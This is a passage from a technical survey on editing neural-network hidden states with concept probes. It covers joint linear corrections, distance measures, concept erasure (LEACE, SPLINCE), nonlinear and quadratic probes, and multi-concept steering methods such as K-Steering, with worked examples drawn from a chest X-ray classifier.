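ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R

where every column of R is the same refusal vector, the average state of refused prompts minus the average state of prompts that the model answered. To meet the first condition, the method finds the directions perpendicular to all the stored benign states and lets Δ respond only to the part of a state that lies along them. It then fits the second condition by least squares, with a penalty on large entries.

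Suppose, for example, that the only stored benign state is (1, 0) and the only malicious one is (1, 2). Then Δh can depend only on the second entry, and it equals half of that entry times the refusal vector. The benign state gets no edit and the malicious one gets the full vector. A new benign prompt with the state (1, 0.2) gets a tenth of the vector, so new benign prompts are protected only to the extent that they resemble the stored ones.

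This approach can also run out of dimensions. If the benign states span the whole space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the only matrix that leaves them exactly unchanged is zero. An editor then has to use directions in which the benign states have only small components. Sheng and colleagues describe the benign edits as nearly zero, and their plots show benign states staying almost in place while malicious ones move.

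AlphaSteer doesn't need a probe for each concept it protects, which helps when nobody can list everything that should stay the same. But when it does edit a state, it adds roughly the whole refusal vector and holds no readings fixed. The doctor instead wants to edit a particular X-ray and keep 11 of its readings. The two kinds of protection can be combined, because applying the earlier projection, I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹H, to Δh keeps those readings fixed and still leaves the stored benign states alone.

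## Which small edit to make, and how distance is measured

The doctor's 13 probes constrain at most 13 of the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state. Edits that differ only in the remaining 4,083 give the same readings, and the joint correction is the shortest of them. Choosing the shortest assumes that a change of a given length matters equally in every direction. A different measure of distance gives a different edit with the same readings, so the choice of measure determines how the edit changes everything the probes don't measure.

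### A price for each direction

We can measure the size of an edit δ by ½δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes this value positive for every nonzero edit. If M is diagonal, each entry of the hidden state has its own weight. Off-diagonal entries increase or decrease the measured size when two entries change together. With M = I, the measure is half the squared Euclidean length of δ.

The Lagrange-multiplier argument used for ordinary length now gives Mδ = Wᵀλ in place of δ = Wᵀλ. The cheapest edit that satisfies Wδ = r is therefore

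δ = M⁻¹Wᵀ(WM⁻¹Wᵀ)⁻¹ r

The matrix WM⁻¹Wᵀ replaces the Gram matrix, so whether two probes interfere depends on how distance is measured as well as on the angle between them.

To see the effect, we add a third entry to the two-probe example, so that w1 = (1, 0, 0) and w2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Neither probe reads the new entry. Across the data, every entry has variance 1, and the first and third have covariance 0.5. The others are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the network's final score is the first entry plus the third. For targets of 1 and −1, three costs give three edits:

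| What the cost measures | Edit | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | (1, −3, 0) | 1 |
| Distance relative to the spread of the data | (1, −3, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Change in the network's output | (1, −3, −1) | 0 |

The two targets fix the first two entries, whatever M is. The third entry can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on M. If a third probe read that entry and we kept its reading unchanged, all three edits would be (1, −3, 0).

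### Following the correlations in the data

The second row uses M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. A step of a given length then counts as a smaller distance in directions where real states vary a lot than in directions where they hardly vary. The square root of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the Mahalanobis distance. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) derives it as ordinary length after whitening, which rescales the states so that they have variance 1 in every direction.

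With this cost, the edit is

δ = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹ r

The edit changes each entry by the amount that a linear regression on the readings would predict. ΣWᵀ holds the covariances between the entries and the readings, and WΣWᵀ holds the covariances among the readings. In the example, states whose first entry is higher by 1 have a third entry 0.5 higher on average, so the edit raises the third entry by 0.5.

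The covariance edit can also recover a steering vector from a probe. In the earlier film-exposure example, the probe for edema was (1, −1) and the steering vector was (1, 0). If edema and exposure vary independently, the covariance edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 is (1, 0).

The formula doesn't invert Σ, so it works even with fewer sample states than the hidden state has entries, as long as WΣWᵀ is invertible. The edit is a weighted sum of the sample states' deviations from their average, so it stays within the directions in which those states vary. A small sample still makes the covariance estimates noisy.

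This way of measuring distance makes sense when the correlated features are part of the concept the doctor means to edit. The third entry should change along with edema if it encodes blurred blood vessels, a usual sign of edema, but not if it encodes that a technician took the X-ray at the bedside, as is common for very ill patients. The covariance matrix can't distinguish the two cases. When the correlation is an accident of the data, ordinary length is safer, or the doctor can train a probe for the nuisance feature and keep its reading fixed.

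Ordinary length has its own weakness, because it depends on the units of the entries. For a probe with weights (1, 1), the shortest edit that raises the reading by 2 is (1, 1). If we record the second entry in units half as large, the shortest edit becomes (1.6, 0.4) in the original units. The covariance edit is the same whichever units we use.

Covariance also changes which probes interfere. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, yet a covariance edit that raises the first reading by 1 also raises the second by 0.5 unless the edit is constrained to keep the second fixed.

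### Keeping the model's predictions steady

A third option is to measure how much an edit changes the model's predictions. Park and colleagues do this for the final hidden state of a language model. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that state with the token's output vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. Park and colleagues measure the change in these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

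For a small edit δ, the KL divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. An edit that raises the scores of all the likely tokens equally therefore produces almost no KL divergence, however long it is.

F changes as the state moves, so a large edit needs more than one use of the formula. Let φ(h) be the average output vector, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The theorem behind their method, dual steering, is that if some state with the required reading minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions, it satisfies

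φ(h') = φ(h) + t w

for some number t. Ordinary steering adds the probe direction to h, while dual steering adds it to φ(h).

The theorem also covers side effects. Suppose the model is completing "He is my" and the edit should change male to female. Probability should move from "father" to "mother", and the probability of "friend" should stay the same. If the reading determines the odds between the two words in each such pair, and these odds are the same for every pair, then the edit that changes the whole prediction least also changes the rest of the prediction least.

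In practice, the method takes many small steps. At each step it recomputes F, solves (F + αI)v = w for v, and moves the hidden state a short distance along v. The small number α is needed because a confident model may give nearly all the probability to "father" and "uncle". F then contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and Fv = w may have no solution.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and English versus French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with pictures. They compared it with ordinary steering at the same probability of the target concept. They measured side effects by the total probability of the paired outputs, the KL divergence of everything except the concept, and changes in the ranking of outputs. Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main comparisons.

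In one test, the goal was to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Along the way, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the two forms. In another test, the caption was "a photo of one cat" and the target was a dog. Partway through ordinary steering, the top-ranked picture showed a cat and a dog together.

Ordinary steering sometimes kept the KL divergence low too, especially when it moved along the difference between class averages, though the ranking of unrelated outputs could still shift. The theorem also requires a probe whose reading determines the concept's probability everywhere on the target hyperplane. Park and colleagues call this requirement stringent, and a probe trained on a limited dataset may not meet it.

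### The same idea at earlier layers

Most editing takes place before the final layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the output cost back through the network. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the edited one. A small edit δ changes the final state by about Jδ, so the cost becomes

½δᵀ(JᵀFJ)δ

Their probe reads the final state, so its direction at the edited layer is q = Jᵀw. For one concept, they prove that the smallest edit, with distance measured by JᵀFJ, is a multiple of (JᵀFJ)⁺q, where ⁺ again denotes the pseudoinverse. As in dual steering, they add a small multiple of the identity to JᵀFJ before solving, and they repeat the calculation as the state moves.

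The experiment covered three verb endings at four target probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9. The side effect was the KL divergence among the tokens outside the concept. The table shows the median of each rival method's side effect divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. For the two larger models, it covers only early and middle layers.

| Rival | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
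|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference of class averages | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Best of five steering methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with ordinary length as the cost | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the best evidence for the choice of distance, because only the distance measure changes. FishBack had the smaller side effect in 80%, 70% and 87% of these cases. At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the difference was no longer significant.

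These comparisons leave out cases in which either method failed to reach the target. The measure also ignores probability that moves between verbs, or proportionally from verbs as a group to other words. Verb endings show up directly in the next token, which suits a distance based on that token. Later tokens can also draw on an edited state through attention, and this distance doesn't count that effect.

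The metric also assigns almost no distance to edits in most directions. In the larger models, Wang and colleagues estimate that it is concentrated in about three to six of the 4,096 dimensions. Computing it takes a few hundred partial runs of the network for each case, which is far more computation than the other two metrics require.

An output-based cost could defeat the purpose of the doctor's correction. Her classifier outputs only the probability of any finding, so the cost measures only how much that probability changes. This is why the third edit in the opening table lowers the unread entry by 1, cancelling the effect of raising the first entry. The edit meets both targets but leaves the diagnosis unchanged. An output-based cost is preferable when the editor can separate the intended change in the output from other changes, as with "father" and "mother".

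### Several concepts with an output-based cost

Both theorems concern one concept, but the Lagrange-multiplier argument extends to several. At the final layer, the condition becomes φ(h') = φ(h) + Wᵀt, with one number in t for each probe. For a small edit, this is the weighted formula with M = F + αI:

δ = (F + αI)⁻¹Wᵀ(W(F + αI)⁻¹Wᵀ)⁻¹ r

At an earlier layer, JᵀFJ replaces F, and WJ replaces W if the probes read the final state. A solver would correct a fraction of the shortfall, recompute F and J, and repeat. This derivation has not been tested as a method, since the experiments in both papers steer one concept at a time.

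The guarantee about side effects is harder to extend to two concepts. With gender and number together, the pairs become groups of four, such as "father", "mother", "fathers" and "mothers". The two readings would have to determine the probabilities of all four combinations in the same way for every group.

### Erasing a concept from every state

Some applications, such as stopping a model from using gender, need one fixed editing rule for all hidden states. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. They prove that a change does this exactly when it makes the average state the same with and without the concept.

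Let u be the difference between the two class averages and h̄ the average of all states. For a concept that is either present or absent, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is

h' = h − u (uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄)) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

LEACE applies the covariance edit for a probe with weights Σ⁻¹u, setting that probe's reading to its average. In the film-exposure example, LEACE detects edema along (1, −1) and removes it along (1, 0).

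Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same rule minimises the average squared distance for every choice of M. M changed the edit in the opening example because the doctor was given a probe and could choose the direction of movement. In erasure, the class averages must become equal, so the movement has to run along u. The only remaining choice is how to estimate the amount to remove from each state, and the estimate that varies least is best under any measure of distance.

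The guarantee is for linear classifiers and holds on average over the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the class averages are equal, a linear score may rank examples with the concept above those without it more often than chance.

### Erasing one concept while keeping another

LEACE keeps the overall change small but doesn't protect any particular concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add this protection with a method now called SPLINCE. It removes all covariance between the hidden states and one concept and leaves their covariance with a second concept unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that keeping the second covariance unchanged is generally stricter than preserving only its size.

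For two binary concepts, let u be the class difference to erase and k the one to keep. SPLINCE subtracts u times v·(h − h̄), where v minimises vᵀΣv subject to v·u = 1 and v·k = 0. This reverses the roles in the weighted formula, because the directions of movement are now fixed and we solve for the detector v. No solution exists if u and k are parallel.

One test used sentences about professions to try to stop Llama models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes, as with "plumber", while keeping factual information about gender, as with "waitress". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. The table shows how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when each score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

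| Model | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 and 15.71 | 0.85 and 12.14 | 0.79 and 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 and 20.2 | 0.88 and 16.32 | 0.81 and 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 and 19.02 | 0.88 and 7.68 | 0.82 and 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence, but that influence still rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance in the hidden states therefore does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour.

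Holstege and colleagues also prove that the extra protection makes no difference if someone retrains a final linear classifier on the edited states without a penalty on its weights, because any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. The choice of projection does matter for a frozen network like the doctor's. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where prioritizing the covariance can distort the states too much.

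### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends LEACE from erasing concepts to switching them. The paper shows that a common way to erase a concept, projecting out its steering vector, equals LEACE when the states have zero mean and variance 1 in every direction. To switch a concept, it doubles the amount that LEACE subtracts. Erasure moves the LEACE probe's reading to its average, and doubling moves it equally far to the other side. Of all affine rules (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that reverse the states' covariance with the concept, this one has the smallest average squared change.

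The rule turns states with the concept into states without it, and vice versa. It also assumes every example belongs to one of the two groups. MidSteer relaxes both requirements, so an editor can turn Snoopy into Mickey Mouse without changing existing pictures of Mickey.

In an image generator, CASteer, a rival steering method, made prompts for Snoopy produce Mickey, but it also turned Mickey into Snoopy. At a strength of 2.5, the similarity of the Mickey pictures to Snoopy rose from 56.0 to 69.6. With *MidSteer* at the same nominal strength, that similarity was 54.8, and *MidSteer* changed Snoopy into Mickey about as well as CASteer did.

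On FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, MidSteer changed pictures of dogs less than CASteer did (34.4 against 48.5). It changed pictures of Pikachu, SpongeBob and legislators more (50.8 against 36.5 for SpongeBob). So minimising the average change in the hidden states did not minimise the change in pictures of every unrelated subject.

### Direction and length

All three distance measures treat an edit as a displacement, which usually changes both the direction and length of the hidden state. For example, the doctor's joint correction turns the toy state (1, 2, 0.5) by about 28 degrees and makes it a third longer.

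Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether a hidden state's direction or its length carries the concept. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes did about as well on states rescaled to length 1 as on the original states. Probes given only the length did little better than chance.

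An edit can hit its target without changing the concept much. For example, doubling the toy state raises its edema reading from 3 to 8, because w·h doubles, but leaves the state's direction unchanged. Training the probes on states scaled to length 1 rules this out, but their readings are then no longer linear in the original state.

The state's length still matters for the rest of the text. Some methods rotate the state toward a steering vector and keep its length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated states until their cosine with the vector was 0.7. Making these states 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, and changed the effect on the target concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has less room for other information. They edited only one layer per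 model and used one kind of steering vector.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changing a hidden state's direction with changing its length, where both changes move the state equally far. Changing the direction raised the model's prediction error up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length, but changing the length did more damage to subject–verb agreement.

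Adding h itself as a row of W, with a shortfall of zero, limits the change in length by making the edit perpendicular to the state. An edit a fifth as long as the state then lengthens the state by only 2%, and the probes still meet their targets exactly.

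## Editing through nonlinear probes by iterative optimisation

The formulas so far assume linear probes, whose readings change at the same rate at every hidden state. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect a concept even when no flat boundary separates the hidden states that contain it from those that don't. But the rate at which its reading changes depends on the hidden state, so no fixed matrix can convert shortfalls from the target readings into an edit.

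### Probe directions that depend on the state

Let q_i(h) be the reading of probe i at hidden state h. The reading increases fastest along the gradient of q_i, the vector of its derivatives with respect to the entries of h. This gradient is w_i everywhere for a linear probe, but for a nonlinear probe it depends on h, and so does its overlap with the gradients of other probes.

Suppose one probe computes h₁ from a state (h₁, h₂) and another computes h₁h₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (h₂, h₁). The cosine similarity between these gradients is 0.71 at the state (1, 1), zero at (1, 0) and −0.71 at (1, −1). A gradient step that raises one concept can therefore raise the other on some inputs and lower it on others.

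Starting from (1, 1), where both readings are 1, we want to raise the first reading to 2 while holding the second at 1. The joint correction, with the gradients as probe directions, gives the edit (1, −1). This moves the state to (2, 0), where the readings are 2 and 0, so the second reading is 1 below its target. Recomputing the gradients at (2, 0) and correcting again gives (2, 0.5), which meets both targets.

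Two rounds are enough here, but in general this procedure may not converge, and the state it finds need not be the closest one. By the Lagrange condition, the edit that reaches the closest state is still a weighted sum of the probes' gradients, but these are gradients at the edited state, which we don't know until we have solved the problem.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Laguna and colleagues start from the same request as the doctor's. They look for the state h' that is closest to h and satisfies q(h') = c', where q(h') lists the probe's outputs and c' lists the requested concept values. They then replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

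λ · L(q(h'), c') + d(h, h')

The concept loss L is the cross-entropy between the probe's outputs and the requested values. The distance d is Euclidean in the main experiments, and the positive number λ weights the concept loss.

The search starts at h' = h. At each step, Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, moves h' in a direction that lowers the total. The search stops when the state barely changes or after a set maximum number of steps.

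The penalty simplifies the computation, and the penalised problem has a sensible answer even when no finite state satisfies the constraint. For example, a doctor who rules out edema requests an output of exactly 0, but the probe's outputs pass through a sigmoid, so they are always strictly between 0 and 1.

This problem has no misleading local minima when the probe is linear, but with a nonlinear probe the search can end in different places depending on the starting point and step size.

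### What happens to the other concepts

In the experiments, a simulated user corrects a random subset of the concepts. The pseudocode copies all the predicted values into c', then overwrites the chosen ones with the true values. Every other concept keeps its prediction as its target, so the method discourages changes to it but doesn't rule them out.

The copied values stay as probabilities, because Laguna and colleagues specify that the predictions are sigmoid outputs and the pseudocode doesn't round them. If the network gives fracture a probability of 82%, the target for fracture is 0.82. Rounding the targets would make the optimisation push every concept the doctor left alone towards 0 or 1.

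The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a reading is the current probability minus the target. Fracture starts at its target of 82%, so its derivative is zero and it contributes nothing to the first step. If the edema correction lowers the fracture probability to 67%, the derivative becomes −0.15, and later steps push the reading back up.

This hold is much weaker for confident predictions. Lowering a held reading from 6 to 5 changes its probability only from 99.8% to 99.3%, while lowering one from 0.5 to −0.5 changes it from 62% to 38% and adds about 70 times as much to the loss. Readings of near-certain concepts can therefore drift a long way while adding almost nothing to the loss.

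With linear readings, squared loss and squared distance, the objective becomes

λ‖Wδ − r‖² + ‖δ‖²

Dividing by λ gives the penalised linear solve from earlier, with μ = 1/λ.

### Choosing λ

A larger λ brings the probe's outputs closer to the request and moves the state further. The doctor's edema probe, with weights (3, 0, 4), shows the size of the effect. The table gives the edema probability after an edit that starts at 95% and requests 0, with no other concepts involved:

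| λ | With squared distance | With plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 25% |
| 3.2 | 12% | 6% |

When the penalty is plain distance, the smallest λ produces no edit, because even the first small movement increases the penalty by more than it reduces the concept loss.

Laguna and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on synthetic data and animal photographs. Higher values made the corrections more effective. But on the synthetic data, a plot of the two main directions of variation showed that many edited states left the region of ordinary states at λ = 0.4, while at 0.2 they mostly stayed close. The main experiments used 0.8, which the researchers chose as an average case without tuning, so many of the edited states in those experiments were probably unusual, at least on the synthetic data.

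With cosine distance, which ignores changes in length, the original networks responded less well to corrections. On the animal photographs, correcting concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

### How much the corrections helped

Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as its average prediction loss before an edit minus its average loss after one. A positive value means that supplying concept values improves the final prediction. They tested this by giving the networks true values for more and more concepts. The table shows how well linear probes detected the concepts in the original networks, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

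| Data | Concepts | Probe AUROC | Did corrections help the original network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.716 | Yes |
| Animal photographs | 85 | 0.991 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 13 | 0.743 | No |

The probes were weak in both the X-ray and synthetic experiments, but in the synthetic ones the predictions still improved as more concepts were corrected. Weak probes alone therefore don't explain the X-ray result. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the X-ray network did not rely much on these concepts.

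The animal result is less impressive than it looks, because all photographs of a species share the same 85 attribute labels, and a full set of true values is almost enough to identify the species. The synthetic data provide a harder test, in which the answer also depends on 90 unlabelled concepts. There the ordinary network predicted better than a concept bottleneck model, because it could still use information outside the labelled concepts.

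The main experiments all used linear probes. In separate tests on the synthetic data and the animal photographs, a probe with one hidden layer made corrections more effective. But a nonlinear probe can have steeper gradients, so the same λ may also produce a longer edit. Unless the edits are matched in length, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better edit directions.

Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the X-ray networks for intervenability so that they would respond to corrections. They left the layers up to the edited state unchanged, set a random half of the concepts to their true values, and trained the later layers to give the right answer from the edited states. Corrections then improved the X-ray predictions beyond those of a concept bottleneck model. Fine-tuning also raised the AUROC for the final prediction from 0.789 to 0.808 without corrections.

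Two other ways of fine-tuning with concept labels did not work on the X-rays. One trained the network to predict the concepts as an extra task, and the other appended the concept values to the hidden state.

This is a practical remedy for the doctor, but it changes what a successful correction means. The later layers have learned to use whatever change the edit makes to the state, and they could learn this even if the original network had not used the probe's directions.

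### Later work on correcting concepts

Several later methods train the network so that a correction needs no search. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) connects related concepts in a learned graph, and a correction to one spreads to its neighbours in a single pass instead of leaving their readings fixed. This makes sense when the doctor's correction is also evidence about related concepts, for example if ruling out pneumonia makes fluid in the lungs less likely.

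*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds an encoder and a decoder to an image generator. During training, the encoder re-encodes each edited state, and a loss penalises any disagreement with the requested concepts. After training, a user changes a concept by swapping its scores, such as those for "smiling" and "not smiling". This keeps the scores in their usual range and removes the need to choose an edit strength.

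*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) builds a concept bottleneck model that approximates an existing network, and uses it to find and replace the concepts that lead the network to confuse classes. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer of concepts to a language model. In a small demonstration on reviews, reducing the "Economy" concept changed some classifications from negative to positive, which a user who doesn't care about prices might want.

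### K-Steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use a nonlinear probe to steer several behaviours of a language model at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small network to classify hidden states by conversational tone or debating style. Its steering loss is the average score of the labels to avoid minus the average score of the target labels. The edit is a step down the gradient of this loss:

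h' = h − α∇(steering loss)

Unlike Laguna and colleagues' objective, this loss contains no target values and no distance term. It does not protect labels that are on neither list. The user controls the size of the edit only through α and the number of steps.

A single step is still a form of summed correction, because the loss averages the labels' scores and its gradient is therefore the average of their separate gradients. The gradient directions adapt to the hidden state, but the step does not correct for their overlap. An editor could correct for it by using the classifier's gradients in the joint correction and recomputing them after each step, as in the two-entry example.

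Oozeer and colleagues compared one step of K-Steering with an average of ordinary steering vectors, one per label. For each combination of labels, they chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent. A separate classifier, which they never used for steering, then read the model's final layer. The table shows the average increase in its probabilities for the target tones, first for averaged vectors and then for K-Steering:

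| Target tones | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 and 0.37 | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.24 and 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 and 0.21 | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.12 and 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04 and 0.09 | 0.00 and 0.07 | 0.03 and 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in every case except two tones on Mistral, although the paper claims a win there too.

The largest possible increase shrinks as more tones are targeted, so the smaller numbers for three tones are not evidence that interference grew. The classifier's probabilities for the six tones sum to 1, so their average is always 1/6. Averaged over all combinations, the largest possible increase is therefore 0.83 for one tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. On OLMo, K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of these maximums.

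The evidence from the generated text is weaker. For each model, dataset and number of labels, the researchers picked the label combination on which the methods differed most according to the classifier. A language model then judged how strongly the answers showed the target labels. It judged K-Steering better in 10 of 15 cases, but in only 2 of the 5 with three labels.

K-Steering's advantage over averaged vectors also disappeared when both methods edited every layer. In six tests that steered toward one debating style and away from another, each method scored higher in two, and two were ties. Taking several small steps generally improved K-Steering, while large steps quickly made the text incoherent.

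These comparisons don't show whether the nonlinear probe accounts for the improvement, because the rival method averages vectors without correcting for overlap and the tests don't include a joint linear correction.

### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe is one of the simplest nonlinear probes. Its reading is

q(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b

where A is a symmetric matrix, and its gradient is 2Ah + w. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, steer by adding α times this gradient:

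h' = (I + 2αA)h + αw

The direction changes with the state, but the whole edit is one matrix multiplication plus a constant. An editor can merge it into the existing weights at suitable points in the network, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only linear and quadratic ones give edits of this form. Their proof is that if the gradient is a matrix times h plus a constant, the second derivatives are constant, so the probe is at most quadratic.

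They also explain what the gradient does if the states with and without the concept each follow a normal distribution. It becomes

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

where μ₊ and Σ₊ are the average and covariance of the states with the concept, and μ₋ and Σ₋ are those of the states without it. The first term pulls toward the average state with the concept, and the second pushes away from the average without it. If the two covariances are equal, h cancels out and the direction is constant.

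If a state h has one entry, with average 2 and variance 1 among states with the concept and average 0 and variance 4 among the others, the gradient is 2 − 0.75h. This falls from 2 at h = 0 to 0.5 at h = 2, so the edit gets smaller as h approaches the states that already have the concept.

Zhu and Khalili tested Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and calculated its score by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Editing with the quadratic probe gave a score of 20.43%, compared with 13.28% for a linear probe and 18.82% for a difference of averages. When they fixed the quadratic probe's editing direction at its average over the training examples, the score fell to 13.47%. The trained probe was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that adapting the direction to each state caused the improvement.

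In the refusal tests, linear probes detected harmful prompts with 92.9% accuracy and quadratic probes with 88.9% to 94.7%, depending on the form of A. The quadratic probe used for steering protected slightly better against attacks than the linear one, so accuracy predicted steering quality poorly.

Zhu and Khalili steer one concept at a time with a fixed α. Several quadratic edits can share one merged matrix if the editor adds them up. But reaching exact targets or correcting for overlap requires dividing by quantities that depend on h, such as the squared length of the gradient. The edit can then no longer be merged into the weights, so the editor has to compute it for every state.

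### Satisfying the probe without changing the concept

An optimiser searches for any nearby state that gives the requested probe reading, whether or not that state represents the concept. The probe was trained on ordinary states, so its readings on other states may mean little. A flexible probe allows more states that give the reading without representing the concept, and many small steps give the optimiser more chances to find one. K-Steering extends a method that other researchers built for adversarial attacks, which deliberately exploit this kind of weakness.

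Swapping the variances in the one-entry example shows how this can happen. States with the concept now have average 2 and variance 4, and the others have average 0 and variance 1. The gradient becomes 0.5 + 0.75h, which is negative for any state below −0.67, including a quarter of those without the concept. Raising the reading from such a state moves it further from the average for states with the concept. The reading still rises because a state far from both averages is more likely to come from the group with the larger variance.

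A probe can also mislead on ordinary states. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says a main weakness of probes is that they detect correlations instead of causal variables. If the edema probe partly relies on film exposure, an optimiser can lower the edema reading by changing the exposure information in the hidden state. Laguna and colleagues likewise warn that edits are likely to be spurious, and may harm predictions, when the probe is inaccurate or the states do not correlate with the concepts.

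Early results for K-Steering show how hard this failure is to detect. Luke, in *steering language models in multiple directions*, checked the edits with a second classifier, trained on separate data from the edited layer. When the target was a casual and concise tone, this classifier gave the two tones an average probability of 0.99 with K-Steering and 0.37 with averaged vectors. Yet when K-Steering was used to steer Qwen2-1.5B toward a casual tone, an answer the model gave about mental health still read like formal advice.

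One answer is weak evidence, and the high probabilities aren't conclusive either, because a second classifier trained on similar states can make the same errors as the first. Luke acknowledges that classifiers at the steered layer may be less reliable than ones that use the final layer or the text, and the later paper used the final layer.

Keeping λ or the step size small lowers the risk because the state stays closer to ordinary ones. Looking at what the network does next is a stronger check. For networks that simulate how a situation unfolds, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to start the intended course of events as well as change an immediate reading. The edit's effect must also differ from those of random edits and edits toward the wrong target.

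### Effective directions vary with context

Even an edit that represents the concept correctly may do little in a particular context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models. They measured a concept by the total probability of next tokens associated with it. For a small edit, the change in this probability is the product of three factors:

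- Capacity is how much the edit changes the model's output scores at all.
- Responsiveness is how easily the probability of the concept's tokens can change. It is low when they are very unlikely or already almost certain.
- Alignment is how well the changes in the scores favour the concept's tokens over others.

The effect of steering fell by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

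Shafran and Geva also computed the best direction for each concept in several neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Different directions might still have had the same effect, so the researchers tested each one in another context. It achieved less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

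The best place to edit also varies. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers considered adding a "green" direction at different words. The last word had over three times the capacity of the earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". As a result, an edit at "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer.

These results support edits that adapt to the hidden state, but they don't show that a nonlinear probe adapts in the right way. The probe's gradient follows what helps to detect the concept, while Shafran and Geva's best directions follow what changes the output. The measure also favours concepts that show up in particular words, so the results may not carry over to an image classifier.

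Their own remedy keeps the probe linear. In any one context, the output responds mainly to a few dozen directions (the median ranged from 23 to 47 across the four models). The researchers average this sensitivity over many examples, keep the 128 most influential directions and train the probe only within them. These "causal probes" improved the median steering score by 17% on Llama and 118% on Gemma, with the other two models in between, but detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. They often steered about as well as a simple difference of averages.

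Restricting probes this way may increase interference between them. The doctor's 13 probes could still be orthogonal within 128 dimensions, but they would have far less room than in the full 4,096. Shafran and Geva steer one concept at a time, so their experiments don't show how much the overlaps would grow.

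## Rotations, gates and learned vectors for steering several behaviours

People who steer language models often care more about how the text reads than about the value of any probe. Most of them add a steering vector, so the simplest way to steer several behaviours is to add several vectors. This mostly failed in the first careful test, in 2024. Later methods reduce interference by rotating the hidden state, learning when to add each vector, or replacing vectors with matrices, but none of them solves for exact probe values.

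### Adding several steering vectors

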